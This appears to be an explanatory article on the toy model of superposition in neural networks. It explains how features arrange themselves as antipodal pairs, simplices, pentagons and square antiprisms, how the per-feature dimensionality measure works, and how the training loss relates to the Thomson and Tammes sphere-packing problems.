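# The geometric arrangement of features in superposition: polytopes, feature dimensionality and sphere packing

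## What are features in superposition, and what does it mean to arrange them?

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, look for features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of Martin Luther King in a sentence. A common working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space. An active feature contributes a component along its direction, and the component is longer when the feature is stronger. When several features are active at once, their components add up.

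A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that, so some of their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that an attempt to read one feature also picks up a bit of the others. Directions can overlap in many ways, but in networks trained on simple artificial data they often form exact geometric figures, such as pairs of opposites, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, reported these figures in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022.

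*Toy Models of Superposition* opens with an example of a network that has five features and only two dimensions to store them in. The features differ in importance, meaning how heavily an error on each one counts. The example varies how often the features are active and keeps the size of the network fixed. If the features are always active, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network stores four features as two pairs of exact opposites and drops the least important. At 90%, it stores all five, spread around the origin as a pentagon.

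### The toy model and its data

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data in which the features are known. They gave these features three properties that they believe real features have: most are rare, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The number x_i is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, and 1−S, the chance that the feature is active, is the density. In most of the experiments all features share the same S. The network squeezes x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

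h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Its i-th column, W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i, and the length of that column is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. This is the ReLU output model, and training adjusts W and b to make the loss small:

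L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so an error on the last feature counted about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first. As the inputs became sparser, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

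The network uses W to map features into h and its transpose, Wᵀ, to read them out, so the readout of feature j is the inner product of h with W_j. This choice matters a lot for the geometry because a separate reading matrix would give each feature a second direction, making it ambiguous which one belongs to the feature.

### Interference, and why the ReLU and the bias matter

Before the ReLU acts, the readout of feature j is

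‖W_j‖² x_j + Σ_{i≠j} (W_j·W_i) x_i + b_j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. The interference between two features has the same sign as the inner product of their directions, so it is positive when the directions are less than 90° apart and negative when they are more than 90° apart.

Without the ReLU, the model has no superposition. This linear version keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest, much as principal component analysis would. Interference of either sign adds to its squared error, and Elhage and colleagues note that the benefit of storing an extra feature never outweighs that added error. With the ReLU, the sign of the interference matters. The features here are never negative, so if an absent feature reads as −0.5, the ReLU turns that into 0, which is the correct answer. Negative interference therefore adds no error when only one feature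 is active.

The smallest case is two features in one dimension, stored as W = [1, −1]. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.3) both come back unchanged. The output differs from the input only when both features are active, so (0.8, 0.3) comes back as (0.5, 0).

How often that happens depends on sparsity. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify this for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The opposite pair errs only when both features are on, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always answering 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p, so the pair is better whenever p is below one half. That baseline is a little weak, because answering with the dropped feature's average instead of 0 reduces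 the error to p(1−p), which lowers the threshold to one third. They also show that no linear readout can recover more than half of the variance of either feature from h, no matter how rare the features are. So sparsity is not enough on its own, and the readout also has to discard the negative part.

For a feature that the network has dropped, the bias supplies the average value as a constant guess, which is (1−S)/2 for this data. For stored features, a negative bias can remove small amounts of positive interference. This is needed in the pentagon, where unit vectors 72° apart have an inner product of about 0.31 and those 144° apart have one of about −0.81. If one feature has the value 1, the ReLU sets the outputs of the two features on the far side to 0, but the two neighbours each have an output of 0.31 when it should be 0. A bias of −0.31 would bring these to 0 as well, but it would also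 lower the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can make up for this, but not for every value of the feature at once, because a nonzero bias shifts small and large values by the same amount, while a longer vector scales them in proportion. The trained pentagons are a compromise, with slightly negative biases and corners slightly off the unit circle.

### Why a storage strategy is a figure

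In the formula for x', the weights appear only as WᵀW. This n-by-n table of inner products is the Gram matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the feature directions, and every other entry is the interference between two features. Two networks with the same Gram matrix and biases give the same output on every input, so they have the same loss.

Rotating or reflecting the hidden space doesn't change the Gram matrix. If R is a rotation or reflection, then RᵀR is the identity, so (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. Conversely, two sets of n vectors in m dimensions with identical inner products differ at most by a rotation or reflection. A way of storing n features in m dimensions is therefore a figure of n points around an origin, regardless of its orientation. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) starts its analysis of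 the model's loss from this symmetry and a second one. When all features are statistically alike and equally important, swapping the labels of two features, along with their biases, doesn't change the loss either.

Any three features stored in a plane form a triangle, if we count flattened ones, so it is less mysterious that polygons appear. Training determines which triangle they form, and an equilateral one is unsurprising when the three features are interchangeable.

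It also follows that superposition is not a property of individual neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular axes, with one neuron for each. Rotating both features by 45° makes each neuron respond to both, but their directions stay perpendicular, so the features still don't interfere. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may therefore be a sign of superposition or of a rotated axis.

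The angles between features are meaningful in the ReLU output model because its readout is tied to the weights that produce the hidden vector. This isn't true of networks in general. If a separate set of weights reads the hidden vector, one can stretch or shear the hidden space by any invertible map and undo it in the next layer, which can change the angles without changing the output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such a map to a small trained digit classifier. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In the ReLU output model, a stretch changes WᵀW and therefore the output, so only rotations and reflections leave the output unchanged.

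### Pairs, triangles and the direction that goes missing

These are the Gram matrices of an antipodal pair (two unit vectors in exactly opposite directions) and of an equilateral triangle of unit vectors, 120° apart:

```
antipodal pair          equilateral triangle

  1   −1                  1    −1/2  −1/2
 −1    1                −1/2     1   −1/2
                        −1/2   −1/2    1
```

Every off-diagonal entry is negative, so when one feature is active, both figures recover it exactly after the ReLU. When two equally strong features are active, the triangle returns both at half strength. When all three are active and equally strong, their vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

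Larger tables can combine such blocks. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form a pair on the axis perpendicular to it. The Gram matrix has the two tables above along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the two groups do not interfere. Reordering the features can scatter the blocks across the table, but it does not change the geometric arrangement.

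The triangle's failure on the all-active input is a clue to where it comes from. Start with three features in three dimensions, one per axis, with no overlap: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Now remove one dimension by projecting everything onto the plane perpendicular to (1,1,1). Each vector loses its component along (1,1,1), which leaves

(2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each of these vectors has squared length 2/3, and each pair has inner product −1/3. The cosine of the angle between any two is therefore −1/2, so the angle is 120° and the three vectors form the equilateral triangle, up to a change of size. The triangle's Gram matrix is 3/2 times the projection perpendicular to (1,1,1), which is how Ivanov and colleagues write it. The Gram matrix of the antipodal pair is 2 times the projection perpendicular to (1,1).

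The same method works for any n. Projecting n perpendicular unit vectors onto the space at right angles to (1,1,…,1) gives n equally spaced vectors in n−1 dimensions, with a cosine of −1/(n−1) between each pair. For n = 4, the cosine is −1/3, an angle of about 109.5°, and the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The figures formed this way are called simplexes.

The missing direction determines how the features are arranged. Projecting three features perpendicular to (0,0,1) drops the third feature. Projecting perpendicular to (0,1,1) gives the first feature its own dimension and makes the second and third opposites, shortened unless they are rescaled. Elhage and colleagues argue that for equally important and equally sparse features, (1,1,…,1) is the best direction to lose, because it represents all the features being active together, which rarely happens when features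 are sparse. They call the resulting simplex in some sense the minimal possible superposition. The pentagon compresses more, fitting five features into two dimensions. This loses three directions, so a single missing vector no longer describes the arrangement.

### What the figures are called, and who found them

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a polygon in two or a polyhedron in three. The features sit at its corners, with the origin at its centre. A regular polygon has equal sides and equal angles. A simplex has one more corner than it has dimensions. Only regular simplices matter here, and their corners are all equally far apart. The first three are the antipodal pair (also called a digon), the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron.

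Uniform polytopes meet looser conditions than regular ones. In three dimensions, the faces must be regular polygons but can be of different kinds, and for any two corners, some symmetry of the whole shape must move one to the other. In the plane, only regular polygons are uniform, and above three dimensions, the faces must themselves be uniform. One example is the square antiprism, which has two parallel squares, one turned by 45° relative to the other, joined by a band of triangles. Its eight corners are all alike, but it has two kinds of face. For interchangeable features, only the corners matter, because if all corners are alike, every feature has the same interference.

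Elhage and colleagues found antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms by training models on interchangeable features and calculating what fraction of a dimension each feature took up. Outside researchers checked the basic results before publication, and their comments appear with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reproduced the plot of dimensions per feature for interchangeable features, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots similar to those of the individual fractions, "with very little fuss". A bug in one team's code is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But all of them trained much the same small model on much the same artificial data, so the replications provide little evidence about other networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there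 was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

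## How is a feature's share of a dimension measured, and which values appear?

In a model with two hidden dimensions, a plot of the weights can show a pentagon. A model with 30 dimensions can't be plotted this way, so Elhage and colleagues needed a number that would reveal such shapes indirectly. They began with an average over the whole model. It stayed almost constant over wide ranges of sparsity, which led them to define a separate number for each feature.

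### The definition

The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The denominator projects every feature onto the direction of W_i, squares the projections and adds them up. The sum includes feature i itself, whose projection is its own length, so the formula is the same as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / (‖W_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²)

The last sum is the total squared overlap with the other features. If it is zero, the feature has a dimension to itself and D_i = 1. If it equals ‖W_i‖², then D_i = 1/2.

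An antipodal pair with unequal lengths shows why it makes sense to call this a share. If W = [1, −a], the first feature has dimensionality 1/(1+a²) and the second has a²/(1+a²), which add up to the one dimension available. Each feature gets half when a = 1, and the shares are 4/5 and 1/5 when a = 1/2. Only relative lengths matter, because doubling every vector multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

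For unit vectors, D_i is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inner products. Each corner of a triangle has an inner product of −1/2 with each of the other two, so the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 and D_i = 2/3. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Arrangement | Inner products with the other features | Sum of squares, including the feature itself | D_i | Features that fit in 30 dimensions |
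|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | all 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Tetrahedron | −1/3, three times | 4/3 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | −1/2, twice | 3/2 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | −1, once | 2 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 5/2 | 2/5 | 75 |

The last column assumes that the model uses only one kind of figure and puts the copies at right angles to one another. In every row, D_i is the number of dimensions the figure occupies divided by the number of features in it. For a simplex with k+1 corners in k dimensions, D_i is k/(k+1).

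For an unlearned feature, D_i is undefined if W_i is exactly zero, because a zero vector has no direction. After training, W_i is usually only close to zero, with some small length ε. If the squared projections of the other features onto its direction add up to 2, D_i is about ε²/2, which is practically 0. If no other feature overlaps with it, D_i is 1, however small ε is. Unlearned features therefore have values near 0 only if the learned features leave no direction empty. That is a reasonable assumption for a model with far more features than dimensions, but D_i should still be read together with the length of W_i.

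Ivanov and colleagues write D_i in two other ways. If M is the Gram matrix WᵀW, D_i is (M_ii)² divided by the i-th diagonal entry of M². It is also ‖W_i‖² divided by Ŵ_iᵀ(WWᵀ)Ŵ_i. The m-by-m matrix WWᵀ is the frame operator, which describes how the features together fill the hidden space. For any unit vector u, uᵀ(WWᵀ)u is the total squared projection of all features onto u. Shi and colleagues point out that D_i is identical to "capacity", which researchers at Redwood Research defined for a slightly different toy model. Results about one therefore carry over to the other.

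### The experiment with 400 features

Elhage and colleagues trained versions of the ReLU output model with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. All features in a model had importance 1 and the same sparsity, which they varied from one model to the next. They report that the number of features had no effect as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

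Their average uses ‖W‖_F², the sum of the squared weights, which is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. If learned features have length close to 1 and the rest have length close to 0, this sum is roughly the number of learned features. Dividing m by it gives the number of dimensions per learned feature.

This ratio falls as features become rarer and the model stores more of them, but it is "sticky" at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2, the model stores about 60 features in its 30 dimensions, and the weights show that they form antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues conclude that these pairs are so effective that the model uses them over a wide range of sparsity. The plateaus reminded them, "very vaguely", of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical conductance of a thin layer of electrons stays fixed at certain fractions while the magnetic field changes.

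An average can hide a mixture. A value of 3/5 could mean that every feature has 3/5 of a dimension, or that some have 2/3 and others 1/2. So for each sparsity level, they also plotted the D_i of every feature as a separate point. The points cluster along horizontal lines:

- 3/4, tetrahedra
- 2/3, triangles
- 1/2, antipodal pairs
- 2/5, pentagons
- 3/8, square antiprisms
- 0, features that the model did not learn

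Five features in three dimensions can form a triangle with a pair at right angles to it, but this arrangement doesn't produce a line at 3/5. The triangle's features fall on the 2/3 line and the pair's on the 1/2 line. There is also no line at 4/5, the value for a simplex of five features in four dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues drew graphs for a few of the models to identify the figures that the lines correspond to. Each feature is a node, and the strength of the link between two features depends on the absolute value of their inner product. Features at right angles have no link. An antipodal pair therefore appears as two nodes linked only to each other, and a pentagon as five nodes all linked to one another.

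Not every point lies on a line. Two of the authors later looked into this briefly and found that the structure often becomes cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help, but they did not explain either effect.

### The missing line at 1 and the line at 0

The average has a plateau at 1, but the points for individual features don't form a line there. Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are dense, feature directions are no different from other directions in the input space. The model still preserves 30 dimensions of information, but these need not align with 30 of the features.

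A short calculation (not from their paper) shows how this affects D_i. Suppose that WᵀW is a projection onto a 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input space. A projection equals its own square, so the Gram matrix formula reduces to D_i = M_ii, the squared length of feature i. The diagonal entries of this projection add up to 30, so the mean dimensionality is 30/400 = 0.075. If the subspace has no preferred orientation, the individual points lie around 0.075, far below the plateau. But ‖W‖_F² is also 30, since it now counts preserved directions instead of learned features, so the average m/‖W‖_F² is exactly 1.

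The line at 0 is strange because all 400 features are equally important and equally frequent, yet the model stores some and ignores others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found the same split in *Emergent phases of superposition*, where they trained the model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, about 50 of which were active in each input. With few hidden dimensions, the features separated into a group with vectors of nearly zero length and a group with lengths of order 1. Within each group, the lengths were almost equal. With enough hidden dimensions, the near-zero group disappeared and the model represented every feature.

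So a feature can have a dimensionality of 0 without being less useful than the others. Nothing in the data favors one feature over another, so which ones the model drops presumably depends on the random starting weights. The rule that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of learned features can also hold only while there are unlearned features left.

Guo and colleagues count represented features differently, using

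r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r is exactly k, whatever that length is. The sum ‖W‖_F² equals k only if the length is 1. For example, sixty vectors with squared length 1.2 give ‖W‖_F² = 72 but r = 60. This matters for figures such as the pentagon, whose trained corners lie slightly off the unit circle. Scaling all five vectors by the same factor moves m/‖W‖_F² away from 2/5 but leaves every D_i at 2/5.

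### How well the results replicate

Besides the Redwood and OpenAI replications of the two plots, Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute obtained consistent plots from very small models. Ivanov and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 3,200 training runs on 1,024 equal features, varying the number of hidden dimensions from 16 to 512 and the sparsity from 0 to 0.99.

In all of these runs, the feature dimensionalities added up to approximately m, falling slightly short at high sparsity. The sum cannot exceed m, so these models use nearly all the space they have. That is good evidence that this way of measuring shares works across a wide range of sizes, but weaker evidence for the particular values, because many arrangements have the same sum.

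### The square antiprism and the line at 3/8

Three dimensions divided by eight features is 3/8, so the line for the square antiprism fits the pattern in the table. But unlike a regular tetrahedron, a square antiprism can vary in the distance between its two squares relative to their size, and D_i depends on that ratio. The following values are calculated from the definition of D_i, not taken from Elhage and colleagues.

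Place eight unit vectors so that four end at height t above the middle plane and four at height t below it. Each corner is then at a distance of √(1−t²) from the vertical axis. The four corners of one square contribute 2(1−t²) to the squared projections along each horizontal axis, so the two squares together contribute 4(1−t²). Along the vertical axis, the eight corners contribute 8t². The frame operator is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries 4(1−t²), 4(1−t²) and 8t², and the dimensionality of every corner is

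D = 1 / (4(1−t²)² + 8t⁴)

D is largest when t² = 1/3. All three diagonal entries of the frame operator are then 8/3, so the denominator is also 8/3 and D is exactly 3/8. A set of vectors like this one, whose frame operator is a multiple of the identity, is called a tight frame. Its total squared projection is the same in every direction. At any other height, the total is larger in some directions than in others, and D is below 3/8.

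The standard square antiprism, whose edges are all equal, is not a tight frame. The edges of its squares have squared length 2(1−t²), and the slanted edges between the squares have squared length (2−√2)(1−t²) + 4t². Setting these equal gives t²/(1−t²) = √2/4, so t² is about 0.261 and D is about 0.366.

Another candidate is the arrangement of eight equal charges on a sphere that minimises their electrostatic energy (the Thomson problem). It is also a square antiprism, but slightly taller. Choosing t to minimise the sum of the inverse distances gives t² ≈ 0.314 and D ≈ 0.374.

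| Square antiprism | t² | D_i | Sum over the eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal edges | 0.261 | 0.366 | 2.93 |
| Thomson solution | 0.314 | 0.374 | 2.995 |
| Tight frame | 1/3 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3 |

Values of 0.374 and 0.375 would be very hard to tell apart on a scatter plot, so a cluster at 3/8 doesn't show whether the network learned the Thomson solution or the tight frame. The value for the version with equal edges is further from 3/8, but still by less than 0.01.

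### Different arrangements with the same values

Rotating the antiprism's top square by any angle leaves the frame operator unchanged, so every D_i stays the same. With t² = 1/3 and no rotation, the figure is a cube. A cube and a tight antiprism therefore both give 3/8, as do the figures at every rotation angle in between.

These shapes don't work equally well for the network. Each corner of the cube has an inner product of 1/3 with three neighbours. In the tight antiprism, each corner has an inner product of 1/3 with two neighbours and about 0.14 with two others, and the rest are negative. If one feature is 1 and the other features and the biases are 0, the squared errors on the other features after the ReLU add up to about 0.33 for the cube and 0.26 for the antiprism. D_i doesn't reflect this difference because it squares every inner product, which discards the sign, while the ReLU sets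 only the negative values to zero.

Two features stored in the same direction have a dimensionality of 1/2 each, just like an antipodal pair. In a comment on Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights can be about 0.71 for both, which puts the features in the same direction. The model then outputs a blend from which the two features can't be distinguished, yet D_i is the same as for an antipodal pair that the ReLU separates almost perfectly.

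Equal values don't show that a figure is regular either. Four unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° all have D_i = 1/2, the same value as two antipodal pairs at right angles, even though the four vectors lie on one side of the circle. Ivanov and colleagues note that the tight-frame condition uniquely determines only the simplex, and even then only up to reversing individual vectors. For example, reversing one vector of the triangle leaves all three features with a dimensionality of 2/3 but makes some of their interference positive.

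Shi and colleagues add that D_i describes only the encoder. It therefore does not measure how accurately the decoder recovers a feature, or whether a larger network would use that feature. For example, an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2 whether or not a ReLU follows, though sparse features are much harder to read without the ReLU.

Identifying a figure therefore requires the inner products themselves. The graphs that Elhage and colleagues drew show the difference between a cube and an antiprism, because the links have different strengths. But the graphs use absolute values, so telling an antipodal pair from two merged features requires the signed entries of WᵀW.

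## Why do features spread out like charges on a sphere?

Trained models arrange eight features as a square antiprism rather than the more familiar cube. Elhage and colleagues took this as a clue, because eight equal electric charges on a sphere repel one another into the same shape. They traced the resemblance to the training loss, which for sparse inputs contains a term that acts like a repulsion between feature directions.

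### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + (1−S)²Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + (1−S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here L_k adds up the average errors over every choice of k active features. When features are rare, L₀ and L₁ dominate. For example, if five features form a pentagon at right angles to everything else in the model, and each has a density of 0.01, exactly one of the five is active in 4.8% of inputs and exactly two are active in only 0.1%.

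L₀ is the error on an empty input, Σ ReLU(b_i)², so it only penalises positive biases. If all importances are 1, the one-active term is

L₁ = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ ReLU((W_i·W_j) x + b_j)² dx

The first sum is the error on the active feature. The second is interference, the error on absent features that are read as present.

Now suppose that every stored feature has length 1 and every bias is zero. A stored feature then comes back exactly, while a dropped one costs ∫x² dx = 1/3. If θ_ij is the angle between features i and j, the interference integral is one third of max(0, cos θ_ij)², which gives

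L₁ = 1/3 × [number of dropped features + Σ_{i≠j} max(0, cos θ_ij)²]

The sum counts each pair of features twice, because each feature interferes with the other. In units of 1/3, storing a feature lowers the loss by 1, and two features at an angle θ below 90° raise it by 2cos²θ. For a fixed number of stored features, the loss depends only on the angles between them, and it falls when features less than 90° apart move further apart.

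Without the ReLU, negative interference costs as much as positive, so the second term becomes Σ_{i≠j} cos²θ_ij. There is a limit to how small this can be. The frame operator of k unit vectors in m dimensions has eigenvalues that add up to k, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared cosines including each vector with itself, is therefore at least k²/m. Subtracting the k self-terms leaves an interference of at least k²/m − k, so the linear model saves at most

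k − (k²/m − k) = 2k − k²/m

Without the ReLU, storing k features as evenly spread unit vectors in m dimensions reduces the total squared error most when k = m. The reduction is then m, and adding one more feature lowers it by 1/m. In the plane, two features at right angles reduce the error by 2, a triangle reduces it by 1.5, two antipodal pairs leave it unchanged, and a pentagon is worse than storing no features. Changing the vectors' lengths can't raise the reduction above m, because WᵀW has rank at most m and so differs from the n-by-n identity matrix by a total squared error of at least n − m. With the ReLU, two antipodal pairs reduce the error by 4.

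### Counting what each figure saves

In the plane, at most four features can all be at least 90° apart. Adding a fifth forces at least two of them closer than 90°, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of representing it outweighs the interference it causes.

In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72°, and cos²72° is about 0.0955. The ten ordered pairs of neighbours add 0.955 of interference, so the pentagon saves 5 − 0.955 = 4.045. In a regular hexagon, the neighbours are 60° apart and cos²60° is 1/4. Its twelve ordered pairs add 3, so it saves 6 − 3 = 3. The pentagon saves the most, but only about 1% more than two antipodal pairs.

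No arrangement of five unit vectors in the plane has lower one-sided energy than the regular pentagon. A pair of features less than 45° apart contributes more than 1 to the energy, which already exceeds the pentagon's total. If all neighboring features are at least 45° apart, equal gaps give the lowest total, because the energy of a pair is a convex function of its angle over that range.

In three dimensions, an octahedron stores six features as three antipodal pairs, without any loss from interference, and saves 6. A pentagon with an antipodal pair perpendicular to its plane stores seven and saves 6.045. A square antiprism stores eight but saves at most 5.956, when t² ≈ 0.308, where t is the distance of each square from the middle plane. A cube also stores eight and saves 5.33.

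Twelve charges on a sphere form an icosahedron, but a network limited to unit vectors and zero biases doesn't reduce its loss at all by storing 12 features this way. Each feature has five neighbours at a cosine of 1/√5, and the squares of these cosines add up to 1, so the interference adds as much loss as storing the feature removes. The network would do much better by dropping half of the features and storing the rest as an octahedron.

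This count agrees with the experiments on antipodal pairs and the pentagon. It doesn't explain why the square antiprism, which ranks third in three dimensions, appears in trained models. It leaves out the model's ability to adjust its biases and the lengths of its feature vectors.

### What a negative bias changes

As in the pentagon, a negative bias lowers the output for an active feature, so the feature's vector must be longer to compensate. The model reconstructs a feature at full strength, x = 1, as ‖W‖² + b. This equals 1 when the squared length is 1 − b, which is more than 1 when b is negative. Elhage and colleagues give the correction as ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1−b_i), which exceeds 1 only if b_i is a positive number that the model subtracts. They write the bias that way in one passage, but their definition of the model adds it.

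This corrects x = 1 but not smaller values. If we ignore interference and minimise the error over all values from 0 to 1, the best squared length for a small bias is about 1 − 3b/2. Chen and colleagues solved for the pentagon's best length and bias when exactly one feature is active, and found a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. The squared length is therefore 1.370, which is between the 1.282 needed to reconstruct x = 1 exactly and the 1.423 given by 1 − 3b/2.

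It helps to express the bias as a threshold, β = −b/‖W‖². An active feature weaker than β reads as zero. A neighbour at cosine c interferes only if c is greater than β. When all features in a figure are alike, working out L₁ with the best length gives a saving per feature of

(1−β)⁴(2+β)² / (4 × [(1−β)³ + Σ (c−β)³/c])

where the sum runs over a feature's neighbours with c > β. Choosing the best β for each figure gives the last column of this table. The values for the pentagon and the hexagon agree with the losses that Chen and colleagues report.

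| Figure | Dimensions | Features | Saved with length 1 and zero bias | Saved with the best length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 4.05 | 4.76 |
| Hexagon | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5.13 |
| Heptagon | 2 | 7 | 1.56 | 5.25 |
| Octahedron | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pentagon and antipodal pair | 3 | 7 | 6.05 | 6.76 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 5.96 | 7.69 |
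| Icosahedron | 3 | 12 | 0 | 10.40 |

The bias reverses the order. The hexagon now beats the pentagon, and the square antiprism beats both the octahedron and the pentagon with its pair. Including the bias therefore accounts for the antiprism much better than the count with zero bias. But it also makes heptagons and icosahedra look favorable, and neither is among the figures that Elhage and colleagues identified.

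Inputs with two active features probably explain most of this. Chen and colleagues' best hexagon has a length of 1.321 and a bias of −0.618. When one feature is fully active, the network outputs a tolerable 0.25 for each absent neighbour. When both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, their interference adds up before the bias applies, and the network outputs 1.13 for the absent feature, as if it were fully active too. In the best pentagon, the same kind of input gives only 0.56. So polygons with more vertices depend more heavily on features being active one at a time.

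Experiments in the plane give mixed results. In *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a blog post by an independent interpretability researcher, models with six or seven equally important features usually learned a pentagon, and any remaining features either went unlearned or overlapped with one of the five directions. The post outlines Tom Henighan's argument that five is optimal, based on the tradeoff between the loss from ignored features and the loss from represented ones. But some random initializations led to a hexagon. The researcher then took an initialization that had led to a pentagon and replaced only the unlearned feature's initial weights with those from a hexagon run, and the model learned a hexagon.

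The trained weights are close to the size the theory predicts. The square root of the sum of squared weights levelled off at about 2.5 for the pentagon and 3 for the hexagon, while Chen and colleagues' solutions give 2.62 and 3.23. In their training runs, a pentagon never changed into a hexagon, even though the hexagon had a lower loss in that setting. Pentagons may therefore be common because training gets stuck there, so how often they appear is weak evidence that they are the best arrangement.

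### Thomson's charges, Tammes's pollen and spherical codes

The physicist J. J. Thomson raised the question about charges in 1904 while working on a model of the atom. The Thomson problem is to place N equal charges on a sphere so that their total Coulomb energy, the sum of 1/r over all pairs, is as low as possible, where r is the straight-line distance between two charges. On a sphere of radius 1, r² = 2 − 2cos θ, so the Coulomb energy depends only on the angles between the charges, like the energy in L₁.

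In 1930 the Dutch botanist Pieter Tammes, who studied the pores on pollen grains, posed the related problem of how to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Thomson's energy sums over all pairs, while the Tammes problem considers only the closest ones. If the energy of a pair at distance r is 1/r^s, then minimizing the total energy with s = 1 is the Thomson problem. As s grows, the closest pairs increasingly dominate the sum, and in the limit the problem becomes the Tammes problem.

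A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere, in any number of dimensions, in which the cosine of the angle between any two points is at most a chosen value t. The Tammes problem is to find the smallest t for a given number of points. We can also fix t and ask how many points fit. For t = 1/2, a minimum angle of 60°, the answer is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane (where the spheres are circles) and 12 in three dimensions. For other angles, we can draw a cap around each point with an angular radius of half the minimum allowed angle. The points form a spherical code for that angle exactly when the caps don't overlap.

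Spherical codes are relevant to the network because its bias can remove interference. If no cosine in a figure exceeds the threshold β, a feature that is active on its own causes no interference. The only remaining error is the damage the bias does to weak features, and each feature saves (1−β)(2+β)²/4. For an icosahedron, β = 1/√5 is just enough to remove all the interference, and the twelve features save 9.93. The best solution in the table saves slightly more because it uses a lower threshold and allows a little interference.

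Elhage and colleagues note a similar distinction in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Their linear interference sums squared inner products, while researchers in that field often use coherence, the largest absolute inner product. The Welch bound is a lower limit on coherence, but for many combinations of vector count and dimension, no arrangement reaches it.

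This table compares the solutions with the figures from the trained toy models. The angles are the smallest in each arrangement.

| Points | Lowest Coulomb energy (Thomson) | Widest spacing (Tammes) | Trained toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tetrahedron, 109.5° | Tetrahedron, 109.5° | Tetrahedron |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid, 90° | Several arrangements, 90° | Triangle and antipodal pair |
| 6 | Octahedron, 90° | Octahedron, 90° | Antipodal pairs |
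| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid, 72° | A different figure, 77.9° | Pentagon and antipodal pair |
| 8 | Square antiprism, 71.7° | Square antiprism, 74.9° | Square antiprism |
| 12 | Icosahedron, 63.4° | Icosahedron, 63.4° | None reported |

A polygon and an antipodal pair at right angles to it form a bipyramid, which is two pyramids joined at their bases.

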